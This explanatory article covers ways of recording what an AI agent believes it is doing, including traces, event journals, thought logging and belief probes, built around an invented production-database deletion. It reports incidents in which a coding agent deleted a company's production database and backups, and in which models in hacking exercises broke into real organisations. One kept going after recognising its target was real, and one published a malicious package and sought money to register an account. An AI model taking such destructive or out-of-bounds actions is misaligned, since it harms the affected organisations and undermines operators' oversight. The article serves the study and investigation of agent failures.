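# Inspecting what an AI agent believes it is doing: records of task state, goals and decisions

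## What is an agent's operating state, and where is it held?

An AI agent is a language model that a program runs in a loop so that it can use tools and take many steps towards a goal someone has set. Agents now edit code, query databases and browse websites, often for long stretches with nobody watching each step. An agent acts on a picture of its task: what a person has asked for, what it has already done, what kind of system it is working in and why the next step makes sense. This picture is part of the agent's operating state, which is everything that determines at a given moment what the agent will do next. A narrower part, the task state, covers only which steps are to do, blocked, done or cancelled.

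Operators, the people and companies who run agents, can read some of this state directly, but other parts exist only as numbers inside the model. The model itself writes much of the readable part, including plans, progress notes and explanations, so someone inspecting an agent often relies on the agent's own account of what it is doing.

### The agent loop

A language model on its own takes in text and produces text. It cannot open a file or delete a row from a database. A separate program, the surrounding software (engineers often call it a harness), calls the model, carries out the actions it requests and keeps the files and logs. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, sets out the cycle for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent:

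1. The software assembles a prompt. It contains standing instructions, descriptions of the available tools, a message about permissions, a message about the local environment and, at the end, the user's request.
2. The model processes the prompt as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and produces new tokens. It may begin with written reasoning, also known as a chain of thought. It then produces either a message to the user or a tool call, which is a structured request such as "run this command in this folder".
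3. If there is a tool call, the software executes it and adds both the call and its output to the end of the prompt.
4. The software sends the longer prompt back to the model. The cycle repeats until the model produces a message to the user instead of another tool call.

One user request can lead to hundreds of tool calls. The text available to the model at a given step is its context, and the context window is the limit on how much text the model can take. Codex resends the whole history with each call to the model, so each call is self-contained and the model works out where it is in the task by processing the history from the beginning.

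Aghzal, Geva and colleagues (2026), in *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?*, put the same cycle in a general form:

- *h*(*t*) = *u*(*h*(*t*−1), *x*(*t*))
- *a*(*t*) = *π*(*h*(*t*), *x*(*t*))
- *E*(*t*+1) = *f*(*E*(*t*), *a*(*t*))

Here *x*(*t*) is the latest observation, turned into tokens; *h*(*t*) is the history the agent carries; *a*(*t*) is its action; and *E*(*t*) is the condition of the outside world. The rule *π* picks the action using only the history and the observation. Models choose their words with some randomness, but if two different worlds have so far produced the same text, the agent has the same chance of taking any given action in both, however different the consequences.

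### An invented case: the staging database

In an invented example, a company keeps a live customer database, called production, and a copy for trying out changes, called staging, which is full of made-up accounts. An engineer tells an agent to delete the test accounts from staging. The week before, a colleague had mistakenly pasted production's address into the staging settings. The agent opens the connection named "staging", searches for accounts with no payment on record, and deletes the 1,240 it finds. These would have been test accounts in the real staging database, but in production they belong to people on a free trial.

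The records all look normal. The runtime log, which the surrounding software writes as events happen, lists well-formed delete calls, each followed by a success code. The agent's task list has one entry, "clean up staging", marked as done. The word "staging" appears throughout the records, but only as the name of a connection or a job. Neither the engineer nor the agent ever wrote down the assumption that led to the damage, which was that this connection led to the staging copy of the database and that nobody needed the data in it.

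### Software, text and activations

The surrounding software holds the conventional program state: files, queues of pending calls, passwords, permissions and the runtime log. In the invented case, it also holds the address that "staging" refers to, which is the one fact that could have prevented the loss. The model has no access to that address unless the software or a tool call puts it into the context.

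The permissions described in the model's text can differ widely from those the software enforces. The permissions message in Codex describes a sandbox, a set of limits on which files and network connections a command may access. According to Bolin, the sandbox covers only Codex's own command-line tool, and tools that a user connects from elsewhere have to enforce their own limits. An agent that reached its database through one of those outside tools could therefore have limits described in its context but none enforced on its delete calls.

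The context is the second place that holds the operating state, and much of it is text written to steer the agent, including the instructions, the request and the plan. Codex gives the model a planning tool for writing and updating a task list, and each update stays in the history. The environment message in Bolin's sample contains only the current folder and the type of command line, neither of which would help an agent tell staging from production. When a setting changes during a conversation, Codex, where it can, adds a new message instead of editing the old one, because keeping the start of the context unchanged lets the provider reuse earlier computation. The outdated message therefore remains in the context before the current one, and the model has to infer which applies.

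Long tasks outgrow the context window, so software trims and rewrites the history. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, offers developers three ways to manage this. Compaction replaces the contents of the window with a summary. Tool-result clearing removes old outputs but keeps the record that the call happened. Memory lets the agent write notes to storage outside the window and use them in later sessions. All three change the information the agent acts on. Suppose the invented agent's first search had returned rows with plausible surnames and logins from that morning. After clearing, the context would still show that the search took place, but it would no longer contain those rows, which were the best evidence against "this is staging".

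An operator cannot always read what the model rereads. Codex receives the model's reasoning as a short summary and an encrypted block, which OpenAI's servers can decrypt when Codex sends it back with the next request. In an early version of compaction, the model wrote a readable summary. The current version returns an encrypted item that, in Bolin's description, "preserves the model's latent understanding of the original conversation". The agent can continue from this item, but the operator cannot read it to check what it contains.

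The remaining place is the model's activations, the numbers that a neural network computes internally as it processes text. The network computes them from the context at every step. Providers store some of them for a while to save computation, which is the reuse that Codex's unchanging openings make possible, but the same model would produce them again from the same text, apart from tiny numerical differences. If the agent concludes something but doesn't put it into its context or a file, it therefore has to reach that conclusion again at the next step from whatever clues the text still contains. For the invented agent, those clues are the request and the name of the connection, both of which point to staging every time.

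An experiment with a small open model suggests that activations can hold part of a decision before the model writes any text. Aghzal and colleagues had Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct carry out tasks on live websites and gave it a list of the actions available on each page. Of the 2,071 actions it took in 300 task runs, 32.6% were invented, meaning they were not on the list. Typically, the model tried to type into a search box that the page did not have. The researchers then trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that takes activations as input, to separate valid actions from invented ones. Using activations from the end of the prompt, before the model had produced any output, the probe scored an AUC of 0.80. This means that, given one invented and one valid action, it rated the invented one as more likely to be invented about 80% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

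The probe detected that an error was coming, but it did not show what the model believed the page contained. The same study suggests that there may be no single place in the network to read such a belief. Turning chosen components up or down corrected at most 8.9% of the invented actions, which led the researchers to conclude that many components contribute together. The text that the model relied on also varied. Scrambling the list of actions changed the model's choice only where the list was its sole source. In about half of the valid steps, the agent had used the same value earlier in the task and recovered it from its own history. Because the context grows with every action, the activations that an investigator wants to interpret differ at each step.

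Some researchers prefer to keep a written record of the agent's understanding outside the model. In *Agentic Cognitive Depth*, Upreti, Sypherd and Belle (2026) use "world model" to mean what an agent maintains about its task, environment, tools and own limits. They count a record as part of the world model when the agent can use it to choose, verify or revise a later action. Developers who move the world model into a file or database can inspect it directly when the agent performs badly.

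Earlier agents were designed with an explicit record of this state. The belief-desire-intention systems in Rao and Georgeff's *BDI Agents* (1995), developed for jobs such as air traffic management, kept beliefs, objectives and the current course of action in separate components of the program. *A Formal Specification of dMARS* (d'Inverno, Kinny and colleagues, 1998) describes beliefs stored as short logical facts that the program adds and removes one by one. If such a system had wrongly recorded the database as "staging", an operator could have looked up the entry and seen the mistake. A language-model agent has no such entry unless somebody builds one.

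### Four questions about one deletion

Saying that an agent "believes" something can mean only that it acts as if the thing were true, and would act differently if it took the thing to be false. Whether the agent has subjective experience is a separate question. The invented case raises four questions about what the agent believes in this sense, and we can answer some of them more fully from the records than others.

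| Question | Answer in the invented case | Where an operator would find it |
|---|---|---|
| What did the agent do? | It deleted 1,240 accounts from the production database | Runtime log, checked against the database |
| What did the engineer tell it? | Delete the test accounts from staging | The request and the standing instructions |
| What does the agent say it is doing? | Cleaning up staging | Task list, replies, written reasoning |
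| What does it take itself to be doing? | Removing throwaway data that nobody will miss | Nowhere |

The philosopher David Chalmers's "thought logging", a running record of what a system believes and wants, would fill the blank in the last row.

The agent's own statement comes close to filling that gap, and in this case the statement is sincere, so far as the word applies. But other agents could have left the same calls, request and ticked entry. One might have noticed the surnames and recent logins, concluded that these were customers, and deleted them anyway because the engineer had said to delete. Another might have known it was in production and read "test accounts" as including people who were testing the product for free. The repairs would differ. Correcting the address in the settings, or having the software show the database's true identity in the context, would have prevented the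 original agent from deleting the customers. Neither change would have stopped an agent that had already worked out where it was, and the agent that misread the request needed a clearer one.

Operators have run into this ambiguity in practice. In April 2026 Cursor, a coding agent running Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the production database of PocketOS, a startup that makes software for car rental firms. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reports that the agent was working on a routine task in staging when it hit an obstacle, and that one call to the hosting provider removed the database and its volume-level backups. The founder, Jeremy Crane, wrote that the agent acted "entirely on its own initiative". An AI-generated summary on an incident monitor, OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), attributes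 the deletion and the 30-hour outage that followed to a misinterpreted task. The delete call is consistent with either explanation, that the agent overstepped or that it misunderstood its task.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes accidents that left a fuller record. The company had given its models hacking exercises and told them the environment was a simulation without internet access. Because of a misunderstanding with an outside contractor, the machines were online, and the models broke into the systems of three real organisations. The models' written reasoning recorded some of what they believed, though how reliably such text reveals what a model believes about its situation varies a good deal.

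It also showed three models going wrong in different ways. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised in all four of its runs that its target was real, but carried on. In two of them, it reasoned that the real company must be part of the exercise. Claude Mythos 5 noted early on that publishing a malicious software package would be a real attack if this were the real internet. It then concluded that the environment was staged, partly because it took the systems' date of 2026 as proof. Fifteen real systems downloaded and ran the package. An internal research model broke into a real company's application, but stopped when it worked out that the machine had no connection to the exercise.

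Anthropic concluded that whether an action is harmful can depend on the model's understanding of its situation, and found no sign of a model pursuing a goal of its own. The second finding matters to operators because an agent pursuing an unsanctioned goal calls for a very different response from one that misunderstands its situation, and a list of break-ins would look much the same in either case. Both findings are Anthropic's judgement of its own models, and it was in talks with METR, an independent evaluator, about an outside review. Anthropic still criticised the lengths to which Mythos 5 had gone, which included trying to raise money for a phone number so that it could register an account, as less than ideal whatever the model believed.

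*Loss of Oversight*, by Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, divides the oversight of AI systems into auditing before deployment, monitoring during operation and investigating after an incident. Anthropic's case belongs to the third category. The earliest break-in dated from April 2026, and the company found it in late July by reviewing 141,006 stored runs. The two affected organisations it had reached had not noticed anything.

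## What counts as an explicit record of what a system believes it is doing?

The record missing in the staging case would have to contain something like "the agent takes this database to be the staging copy". *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (Chalmers, 2025) describes thought logging as a way to produce such records routinely. A thought-logging system would be a separate program that takes the facts about another system's computation, plus any relevant facts about that system's surroundings, and produces a running list of what the system believes, wants and intends.

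Each item on the list is a propositional attitude, a stance such as believing or wanting towards a statement. An entry must specify both the stance and the statement. If a tool detects only that the concepts "kill" and "humans" are active in a network, the statement could be "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". The stance matters too, because a system that believes a disaster has happened is very different from one whose goal is to cause it.

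Chalmers's sample log comes from an imaginary chess program. The program has the goal of winning. It judges, with a credence of 0.8, that moving its queen to f8 will win, where credence is degree of belief on a scale from 0 to 1. It then adopts the goal of making the move, and makes it. A log in the same style for the staging agent might look like this, with invented credences:

- Goal: the test accounts are gone from staging.
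- Judgement (0.95): the database behind this connection is the staging copy.
- Judgement (0.9): accounts with no payment on record are test accounts.
- Goal: delete these 1,240 accounts.
- Action: the delete call.

The runtime log in the invented case contained only the last line. Both judgements were false, and the engineer would have known what to fix after seeing either one.

### What goes into an entry

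Chalmers takes a fuller format from Lewis's *Radical interpretation* (1974), a thought experiment about a man called Karl. An interpreter knows every physical fact about Karl and must work out from them what he believes, desires and means. Lewis writes each finding in a standard form: Karl believes or desires, to degree *d* and at time *t*, the proposition that some sentence expresses in context *c*. The sentence may be in Karl's language or ours.

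The log entry "This is the staging copy" is useless without the context that tells a reader which connection "this" refers to, since an agent may have several open. Lewis later amended the format in a postscript, *Radical Interpretation PS*, because it had no proper place for beliefs about oneself. If Karl has forgotten who he is, he might believe that he himself is a fool while denying that Karl is one. Similarly, an agent working in a team might accept the sentence "the cleanup agent may not touch customer data" without realising that it is the cleanup agent. A record of what a system believes *it* is doing therefore needs some entries in the first person.

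No log could record everything an agent believes. If an agent believes that the connection leads to staging, it arguably also believes "the connection leads to staging or X" for any statement X. Chalmers suggests logging only active judgements, those in use at a given moment, and leaving out dormant beliefs. In a neural network, active judgements would be in the activations and dormant beliefs in the weights, the numbers that training fixes. He also mentions ranking attitudes by significance, or searching for those that meet some criterion.

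The staging agent may never have actively judged which database it was in, just as a commuter doesn't actively judge that the station is where it was yesterday. In that case, a log of active judgements could omit the assumption that caused the damage. A search would be more likely to find it, but somebody would first have to think of asking which database the agent believed it was in.

Chalmers describes two extensions. Reason logging would add links from earlier attitudes to the later ones they helped produce. In the invented case, the engineer would have gone directly to the settings file after seeing a link from "the connection is called staging" to "this is the staging copy". Mechanism logging would add the internal mechanisms that produced each attitude, which is more useful to a researcher than to someone trying to restore a database.

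### Deciding what an internal state represents

A thought logger has to translate numbers into sentences, so it needs a principle for choosing the right sentence. Philosophers disagree about the details, but Chalmers finds two ideas in most of their theories.

According to the information principle, a state represents whatever it correlates with under the relevant conditions, such as those of training. If a unit in a network is active when the input shows a cat and inactive otherwise, that suggests it represents cats. Under the use principle, a state represents cats if it drives processing and behaviour directed at cats. Researchers test for use by intervening on the unit. They increase its activation and check whether the system starts talking about cats.

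Suppose that some pattern of activations appears whenever our agent works through a connection named "staging". Usually a connection with that name does lead to the staging database, where deleting things is harmless, so the pattern correlates with the name, the database and the harmlessness of deletion. We can't tell from correlation alone whether it means "this connection has a certain name" or "nobody needs this data". If suppressing the pattern made the agent hesitate before deleting, that would favour the second reading. But how the agent uses the pattern may not settle its meaning either, since an agent might hesitate for several reasons. Chalmers notes that theorists increasingly combine the principles of information and use, because information works well for perception but less well for abstract concepts, where use does better.

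On many of these theories, what a thought is about also depends on the thinker's surroundings, which a logger may not know. Chalmers avoids this problem by recording a description instead of a name. That is good practice in the staging case anyway, because the false belief that explains the deletion is "The database behind this connection contains only made-up accounts." Recording it as "Staging contains only made-up accounts" would not explain the deletion, since that was true of the real staging database.

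Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, ask when an internal state deserves to count as a belief at all. They assume that a researcher has found a candidate state and a way of decoding it into "true" or "false", and they set four conditions:

- Accuracy: on questions that the model can be expected to get right, the decoded answers are mostly right.
- Coherence: the answers fit together. A model that counts "Paris is in France" as true should count "Paris is not in France" as false, and rephrasing a sentence should make no difference.
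- Uniformity: the same decoding method works across subjects, from the locations of cities to the sizes of numbers.
- Use: the model relies on the state when it decides what to output.

All four criteria come in degrees, and Herrmann and Levinstein show why none is enough alone. Earlier researchers had trained a decoder that was more than 80% accurate on simple facts. When Herrmann and Levinstein added negated sentences, its accuracy fell to between 40% and 60%. The decoder had picked up something that correlated with truth in the original sentences but not elsewhere.

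One paper gives the example of a model advising someone who is about to go out in the rain and can take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple. If researchers alter the model's internal state so that it represents "umbrellas help keep people dry" as false, and the model then recommends the newspaper, they have evidence that the model was using that state.

Herrmann and Levinstein look inside the model partly because they thought, in 2024, that a language model showed little behaviour from which to infer its beliefs. It outputs text, and offering it a bet reveals nothing because it cannot collect the winnings. With agents, behaviour can now provide more of the evidence. For example, an agent that checks a database's address before one deletion but not before another has shown something about what it takes for granted.

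### Explicit and derivable information

Suppose the company's settings file gave the address for "staging", and a separate inventory listed the same address as production's. Anyone who compared the two would have discovered the mistake, but it would be odd to say that the company had an explicit record of it.

*When is Information Explicitly Represented?* (Kirsh, 1990) offers a way to distinguish explicit information from implicit information. As *Mental Explicitness* (Steiner, 2005) summarises the argument, we tend to model explicitness on printed words, which have a definite place and a determinate meaning, keep that meaning when moved, and are directly available to anyone who knows the language. Kirsh puts most weight on availability, saying that explicitness concerns "how quickly information can be accessed" and put to use. The reader must be able to separate the symbols, identify them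 trivially and read them in constant time, which does not grow with the size of the problem. A line in the context that reads "this connection leads to production" meets that standard, whereas a reader given only an address and an inventory would have to work out where the connection leads.

On this account, information is explicit *for* a particular reader. A record meant for inspection has to be explicit for the operator, and the encrypted summary in Codex is not, though it may be explicit for the model.

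Steiner objects that Kirsh's approach does not distinguish what a system could access from what it is accessing now. This objection matters here because our agent might have been able to look up the true address with a single command, but it never did, so the address played no part in its decision. A record of the operating state has to separate the facts an agent could access from those it was acting on.

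### Five tests for a record

From this material we can assemble five tests for an entry that purports to record what an agent believed:

1. **It states a definite content and attitude.** A reader can tell what the statement is, and whether the agent believed it, wanted it or was merely supposing it, without having to work this out from other documents.
2. **It is dated to the decision.** The model recomputes its activations at every step, and Chalmers suggests that a model whose answers shift with the prompt is making different judgements at different times. An entry about the state at ten o'clock may be wrong about five past.
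3. **Its source is named.** The surrounding software, the agent, a second model and an activation reader can all produce an entry, and they go wrong in different ways.
4. **The state it reports helped cause the action.** This is the use principle applied to one decision. A belief that was present but idle does not explain the deletion.
5. **It could be shown wrong.** Herrmann and Levinstein discuss a requirement, due to the philosopher Jacqueline Harding, that a state must be capable of misrepresenting if it is to represent anything. The same goes for a record. If no possible finding would count against "the agent was trying to be helpful", the entry tells an operator nothing.

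In the staging case, the candidates include the same runtime log and task list as before. Suppose also that the agent wrote a line of reasoning just before the delete call, that the engineer questioned it the next morning, and that the software was set up to prompt the agent with a fixed question before any deletion and save the answer in Lewis's format.

| Candidate entry | Content and attitude | Dated to the decision | Source named | Helped cause the action | Could be shown wrong |
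|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runtime log: delete call on "staging", 1,240 rows, success | No: an event, with no attitude | Yes | Yes: software | Reports no state | Yes, against the database |
| Task list: "clean up staging", done | No: a job title and a status | No: written afterwards | Yes: agent | Unknown | Only the "done" |
| Reasoning: "No payments, so these are test accounts" | Yes, but only about the accounts | Yes | Yes: agent | Unknown without an experiment | Yes |
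| Next morning: "I believed I was in staging" | Yes | No: looks back | Yes: agent | Unknown | Only with evidence from the time |
| Before the call: "I believe, 0.95, that this connection leads to the staging copy" | Yes | Yes | Yes: agent, asked by software | Unknown without an experiment | Yes |

The runtime log is the most dependable entry in the table, but it doesn't record any belief. The agent could have composed its answer the next morning without any trace of what it had computed the day before, because by then its context held the request, the job title and perhaps the complaint. The answer may therefore not be the record the engineer wants, even though it looks like one. The line of reasoning was written closer to the event, but it doesn't identify the database, and a reader who already assumed "staging" would not notice the omission.

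No entry, even the one made before the call, can establish whether it influenced the agent's action. The engineer can test this with an experiment, because each call to the model starts from the text in its context. She could restore the context as it stood just before the deletion, add a line from the software saying that this connection leads to the live customer database, and run the model a few dozen times to allow for randomness. If the agent now stops, its action depended on mistaking the database for staging. An agent that had knowingly deleted customers, or had misread "test accounts", would probably still go ahead with the deletion.

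A sudden message about live customers might make any agent more cautious, whatever it believed before, so the engineer should also try a message of similar tone confirming that the database is a staging database. The experiment shows that the action depended on a piece of information, but it does not locate a state inside the model that carried that information.

### The objection that language models have no beliefs

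All of this assumes that the system has beliefs to record, which some researchers deny. Herrmann and Levinstein quote the computer scientist Murray Shanahan, who argues that a bare language model "doesn't 'really' know anything" because all it fundamentally does is predict sequences of words. They object that this argument infers how a system works from what it is for. Evolution selected humans for reproduction, yet humans track the truth about many things because doing so helps them reproduce. A model trained to predict text might come to track the truth for a similar reason. Whether it does is an empirical question, and Herrmann and Levinstein are open to the answer being no.

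Other objections concern what belief requires. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) finds that the main philosophical theories disagree about whether language agents have beliefs. They do if believing something means being disposed to act in certain ways, or being open to interpretation as a believer. On the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel's view, a system without conscious experience could be at most a borderline case of a believer. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) defends a modest middle position, that we can ascribe beliefs to a language model, as we do to animals, without assuming they are just like ours.

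An operator does not need to settle whether a system really has beliefs. Chalmers points out that even a thermostat represents the current temperature and aims at a target temperature, in a sense that requires no mind, and that people who dislike the word "belief" can talk about a system's models and goals. The operator needs such descriptions to predict behaviour, and recent evidence suggests that they do. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) tested whether a model's various outputs fit together as if they came from a single underlying state of belief. Those of early models did not necessarily do so, but those of highly capable models were coherent enough for the description to predict what the models would do. These results do not settle whether such states should be called beliefs.

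Engineers can avoid the problem more directly by defining "belief" for their own purposes. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) call their use of the term "operational rather than philosophical" in *Auditable Belief Updates as a Missing Safety Layer for LLM-Powered Multi-Agent Systems*. They define a belief as a commitment, grounded in evidence, that an agent system stores, updates, queries and allows to influence its actions. Each belief in their design has five fields: its strength, the uncertainty about it, a trace of the evidence, the reliability of the source and a score for how open it is to manipulation.

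This partly answers the objection. A stored commitment clearly exists, because it is in the database, and an entry with an evidence trace does well on several of the five tests. But a language model reads the incoming messages and proposes the updates, so the store is still partly a model's account of the situation. Whether agents act on such stores is also an empirical question.

### Beliefs that nobody stored

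The staging case shows a larger gap in the operational definition. The best short explanation of the deletion is that the agent thought it was in staging, but it never stored a commitment about which database it was in. By Li and colleagues' definition, it therefore had no belief on the matter, and an auditor who inspected the store would find no errors.

The philosophy paper *Inexplicit Information* (Cummins, 1986) discusses this problem using Daniel Dennett's anecdote about a programmer who says that a rival's chess program "thinks it should get its queen out early". The remark is useful because an opponent can count on chasing the queen around the board. But no line of the program's code and no entry in its memory contains anything like that statement. Cummins asks where such information could be, and two of his answers apply to agents.

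A system's belief may be implicit in the order of its operations. A program for diagnosing faulty circuits might check the capacitors only after it has verified the power supply. Reaching the capacitors then implies that the power is fine, without the program having to record it. If the company's software had refused all deletions until it had confirmed the database's identity, reaching the delete step would have implied that the database was staging. The software made no such check, so reaching that step gave no evidence of the database's identity.

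Information can also lie partly in the surroundings. Directions such as "two lefts, then the house opposite the blue car" lead to a particular house only given the actual streets and the actual car. Similarly, the agent's rule to delete every account with no payment on record picked out test accounts only in the real staging database. On this reading, the assumption "these are test accounts" lay in the match between the rule and that database, and was never inside the agent.

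Cummins would not call either of these a belief. For him, a belief requires a representation that the system can use as a premise in reasoning and revise in light of evidence. A system that simply executes a rule does not believe the rule, just as a rubber band does not believe that it should stretch. That seems right for the chess program, but it is less clear for a language-model agent. The agent could have used its assumption as a premise but had no occasion to, and it might well have said "staging" if asked and changed its mind if shown the address.

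The engineer can still record a belief the agent didn't store, but somebody has to construct the entry by questioning the agent or rerunning it with a fact changed, and the entry should name that evidence as its source. "Belief" here has the broad sense of acting as if something were true, so our agent also believed that nobody was logged in to those accounts, that the engineer had authority over them and that no law required the company to keep them. An investigator has to pick out the assumptions that would have changed the decision if reversed and were worth checking.

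Lewis's principle of charity for interpreting Karl has the interpreter ascribe the errors that we would have made on the same evidence. Another of his principles requires that the beliefs and desires ascribed give Karl good reasons for what he did. Both support "it thought this was staging", because a person who had seen only the request and the connection's name would have thought so too. But if the investigator did not know what the agent had noticed, both would support it just as much for an agent that had noticed the customers and gone ahead, because charity leads to an innocent explanation wherever evidence is thin. Lewis also expects beliefs to show in what Karl is disposed to say, unless he has some special reason for deception or secrecy, and an investigator cannot always rule that out.

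### An accurate record of a false belief

The entry "the agent believes that this is the staging copy" invites two different checks. One compares the belief with the world, and the other compares the record with the agent. In the invented case the database really was production, which gives four possibilities:

| | The agent takes it for staging | The agent takes it for production |
|---|---|---|
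| **Entry: "believes this is staging"** | Accurate record of a false belief | False record |
| **Entry: "believes this is production"** | False record, although this *is* production | Accurate record of a true belief |

An engineer who looks up the address and finds that it belongs to production has shown that "staging" is wrong, but not whether the agent believed it. If the agent did believe it, the record was accurate, and the settings file or the information the agent receives needs repair. If it did not, the recording method is at fault, and she has reason to distrust its other entries. The error in the bottom-left cell is easy to miss. An incident report stating that the agent believed it was in production might pass a quick review because it is right about the database, but it would misrepresent an honest mistake as a deliberate act.

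The same distinction applies to Claude Mythos 5's mistaken conclusion that it was in a simulation. If its written reasoning reflected what drove its actions, it was an accurate record, and it was valuable because it preserved the error.

To tell whether a method records an agent's beliefs or just the facts, a tester needs cases in which the agent is mistaken and the tester knows how. Herrmann and Levinstein start with questions that have settled answers and that the model probably gets right, so that a researcher knows what the decoder should find. But a decoder that tracked the facts and ignored the model's beliefs would also do perfectly on such questions. In the staging case, it would have reported "production". Developers can create cases of mistaken belief because they control what the model reads. For example, they can deliberately paste the wrong address into the settings of a practice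 database, then check which database the decoder reports.

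## What can be recorded without relying on the model's word?

A developer who plants a wrong address in a practice database knows both what is true and what the agent read. In an ordinary run nobody has arranged this, but the surrounding software still handles every tool call and result, so it can record them without asking the model to describe anything.

### Traces, approvals and checkpoints

The usual record is a trace, a tree of entries called spans. One span covers the whole run, and each model call and tool call has its own span beneath it. Every span has a start time, an end time, a status and named fields. An engineer can see from a trace how long a search took, how many rows it returned and which call came next.

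The software can also record changes of state, such as a connection opening or a task moving from "to do" to "done". If a tool call needs a person's consent, the software pauses, shows the request and saves the answer with the person's name. It should also save what it showed, because an engineer who would approve "delete 1,240 accounts from staging" might refuse if the same request displayed the production address.

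There are two common ways to preserve an earlier state. A checkpoint is a saved copy of everything the software needs to resume from that point, including the context and any pending calls. An event journal instead stores every change in order, and the software never edits an old entry. To rebuild the state after entry *n*, a program starts from an empty state and applies the entries one at a time:

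- *S*(*n*) = apply(*S*(*n*−1), *e*(*n*))

Here *e*(*n*) is the *n*th entry and *S*(*n*) is the state after it. The "apply" step is ordinary code with no randomness, so the same entries always produce the same state. Rebuilding the state this way is called replay. It uses the recorded outputs, so it doesn't call the model or access the database again. Long journals usually have occasional checkpoints so that a replay can start from the nearest one.

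### A journal of the deletion

The runtime log in the invented staging case contained only the name of the connection. Suppose the software had also recorded the address behind each connection and the exact context it sent with each model call. Suppose too that the database tool accepts at most 500 deletions at a time.

| Entry | Time | Event | Details |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10:00:00 | Request received | From the engineer: "Delete the test accounts from staging" |
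| 2 | 10:00:03 | Model call | Context A sent; model asks to open "staging" |
| 3 | 10:00:04 | Connection opened | Address: production's. Message returned to the model: "Connected to staging" |
| 4 | 10:00:08 | Model call | Context B sent; model asks for accounts with no payment on record |
| 5 | 10:00:10 | Search finished | 1,240 accounts, returned with names and last logins |
| 6 | 10:00:19 | Model call | Context C sent; model asks to delete the first 500 |
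| 7 | 10:00:19 | Approval | Standing rule, written by the engineer's manager in March: deletions on "staging" need no confirmation |
| 8 | 10:00:20 | Deletion finished | 500 accounts, success |
| 9–14 | 10:00:24 to 10:00:33 | Two more rounds of model call, approval and deletion | 500 and 240 accounts, success |
| 15 | 10:00:36 | Model call | Model marks "clean up staging" as done |

The engineer replays the journal to the end of entry 6 to see the state of the task when the agent first asked to delete something. One connection is open, named "staging" but leading to production. The search has found 1,240 accounts. The agent has asked to delete 500 of them, and the software has not yet approved or carried out the request.

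She can also open context C. It contains the request, the message "Connected to staging" and the rows from the search, but not the address, which the software wrote to the journal without passing it to the model. Entry 7 shows a second fault. Nobody had approved deletions in production. The manager had approved them only in the staging database, but the software applied that approval to whatever connection was named "staging".

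### Replaying the context and rerunning the model

Replay recovers the text in the agent's context. Because context C still contains the rows from the search, the engineer knows that the software had not cleared them and that the agent could have noticed logins from that morning. She doesn't know whether it noticed them, or whether it took them for realistic test data.

She might therefore send context C to the model again to see what it does. The new run may not match the old one, because the model's output is partly random. Some providers let developers set a seed, a number that fixes the random choices, but OpenTelemetry's *Gen AI*, a list of standard fields for recording model calls, describes requests with the same seed only as "more likely to return same result". The provider may also have replaced the model since the original run. An investigator therefore needs the name of the model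 that responded (for example, "gpt-4-0613"), which the list records separately from the name the software requested ("gpt-4").

The database has also changed. A new search would no longer find the deleted accounts, so the software has to supply the recorded result instead. The saved context may be incomplete too. Codex, for example, receives part of the model's reasoning in encrypted form, so an operator who kept only the readable summary would be giving the model less context than it had the first time.

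Repeated runs are more informative than one. If the model issues the call to delete the accounts in 27 of 30 reruns, deletion is its typical response to that text. If it never does so in 30, the engineer can be about 95% confident that it would do so less than 10% of the time. Either the original deletion was an unusual output, or the reruns differ from the original in some way she has missed. Reruns measure what the model tends to do with this text, but any reasoning it writes during them is new and may lead to the same call through different steps.

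### What tracing conventions define

OpenTelemetry is an open-source project that sets common formats for traces, so that one company's tools can read records made by another's. Its *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* defines spans for creating an agent and for invoking one. OpenTelemetry's general list of fields for generative AI covers the model and tool calls within a run.

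| What an investigator might ask | Fields that OpenTelemetry defines |
|---|---|
| Which agent and model ran? | Agent name, identifier and version; model requested; model that responded |
| What did the model receive? | System instructions, input messages, tool definitions |
| What did it produce? | Output messages; why it stopped generating text |
| What did the tools do? | Tool name, arguments and result |
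| How much text did it process? | Input, output and reasoning tokens |
| Who approved the action? | None |
| What was the agent's goal, and what did it believe? | None |

A few of the fields record less about goals and reasons than their names suggest. The agent's "description" is free text from the application, such as "Helps with math problems", so it gives the developer's purpose, not the agent's goal in a particular run. "Finish reasons" record why the model stopped producing tokens, such as reaching a length limit. The reasoning field gives the number of tokens the model used for reasoning. If the staging agent had written "these are only test accounts", the trace could include that sentence in the output messages, but only as text from the model.

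Even the context may be missing from the record. OpenTelemetry makes the system instructions and input messages opt-in on the span for invoking an agent, so a developer has to switch them on. According to the field list, messages are likely to contain personal data, and recording tools may filter or shorten them. A company that kept the default settings could have a trace with every model call and token count for the staging run but none of the text that the agent read, so it could not replay context C.

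The conventions are still in development. Greptime (2026), a database company, describes changes in every release from version 1.37 to 1.41. An earlier design recorded each message as a separate event, which made long conversations hard to search, so the project moved to storing the chat history together. In April 2026, Krishnachaitanyakc (2026) proposed a "plan" operation in *Add semantic conventions for GenAI agent planning operation*, which would give an agent's planning its own span. According to the proposal, planning has its own duration and errors, but the change added "zero new attributes". Such a span could show an investigator that the agent had spent four seconds planning, but it would have no dedicated field for the plan. By August, TrueFoundry, which sells software for running AI models, listed "plan" among the current operations and cautioned that these spans do not expose a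 model's private reasoning.

### Decisions made by software

Software can record the real reason for a choice if the software makes the choice. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Utility-Guided Orchestration for Cost-Efficient Tool-Augmented LLM Services*, put a controller around a language model to decide what kind of step comes next: respond, retrieve a document, call a tool, verify or stop. The controller scores each option *a* in the current state *s* and picks the highest:

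- *U*(*a* | *s*) = Gain − *λ*₁ · StepCost − *λ*₂ · Uncertainty − *λ*₃ · Redundancy

The operator sets the weights *λ*. The controller can log every step with its component scores. Those scores determined the choice of step, so the log accurately records the reason for it.

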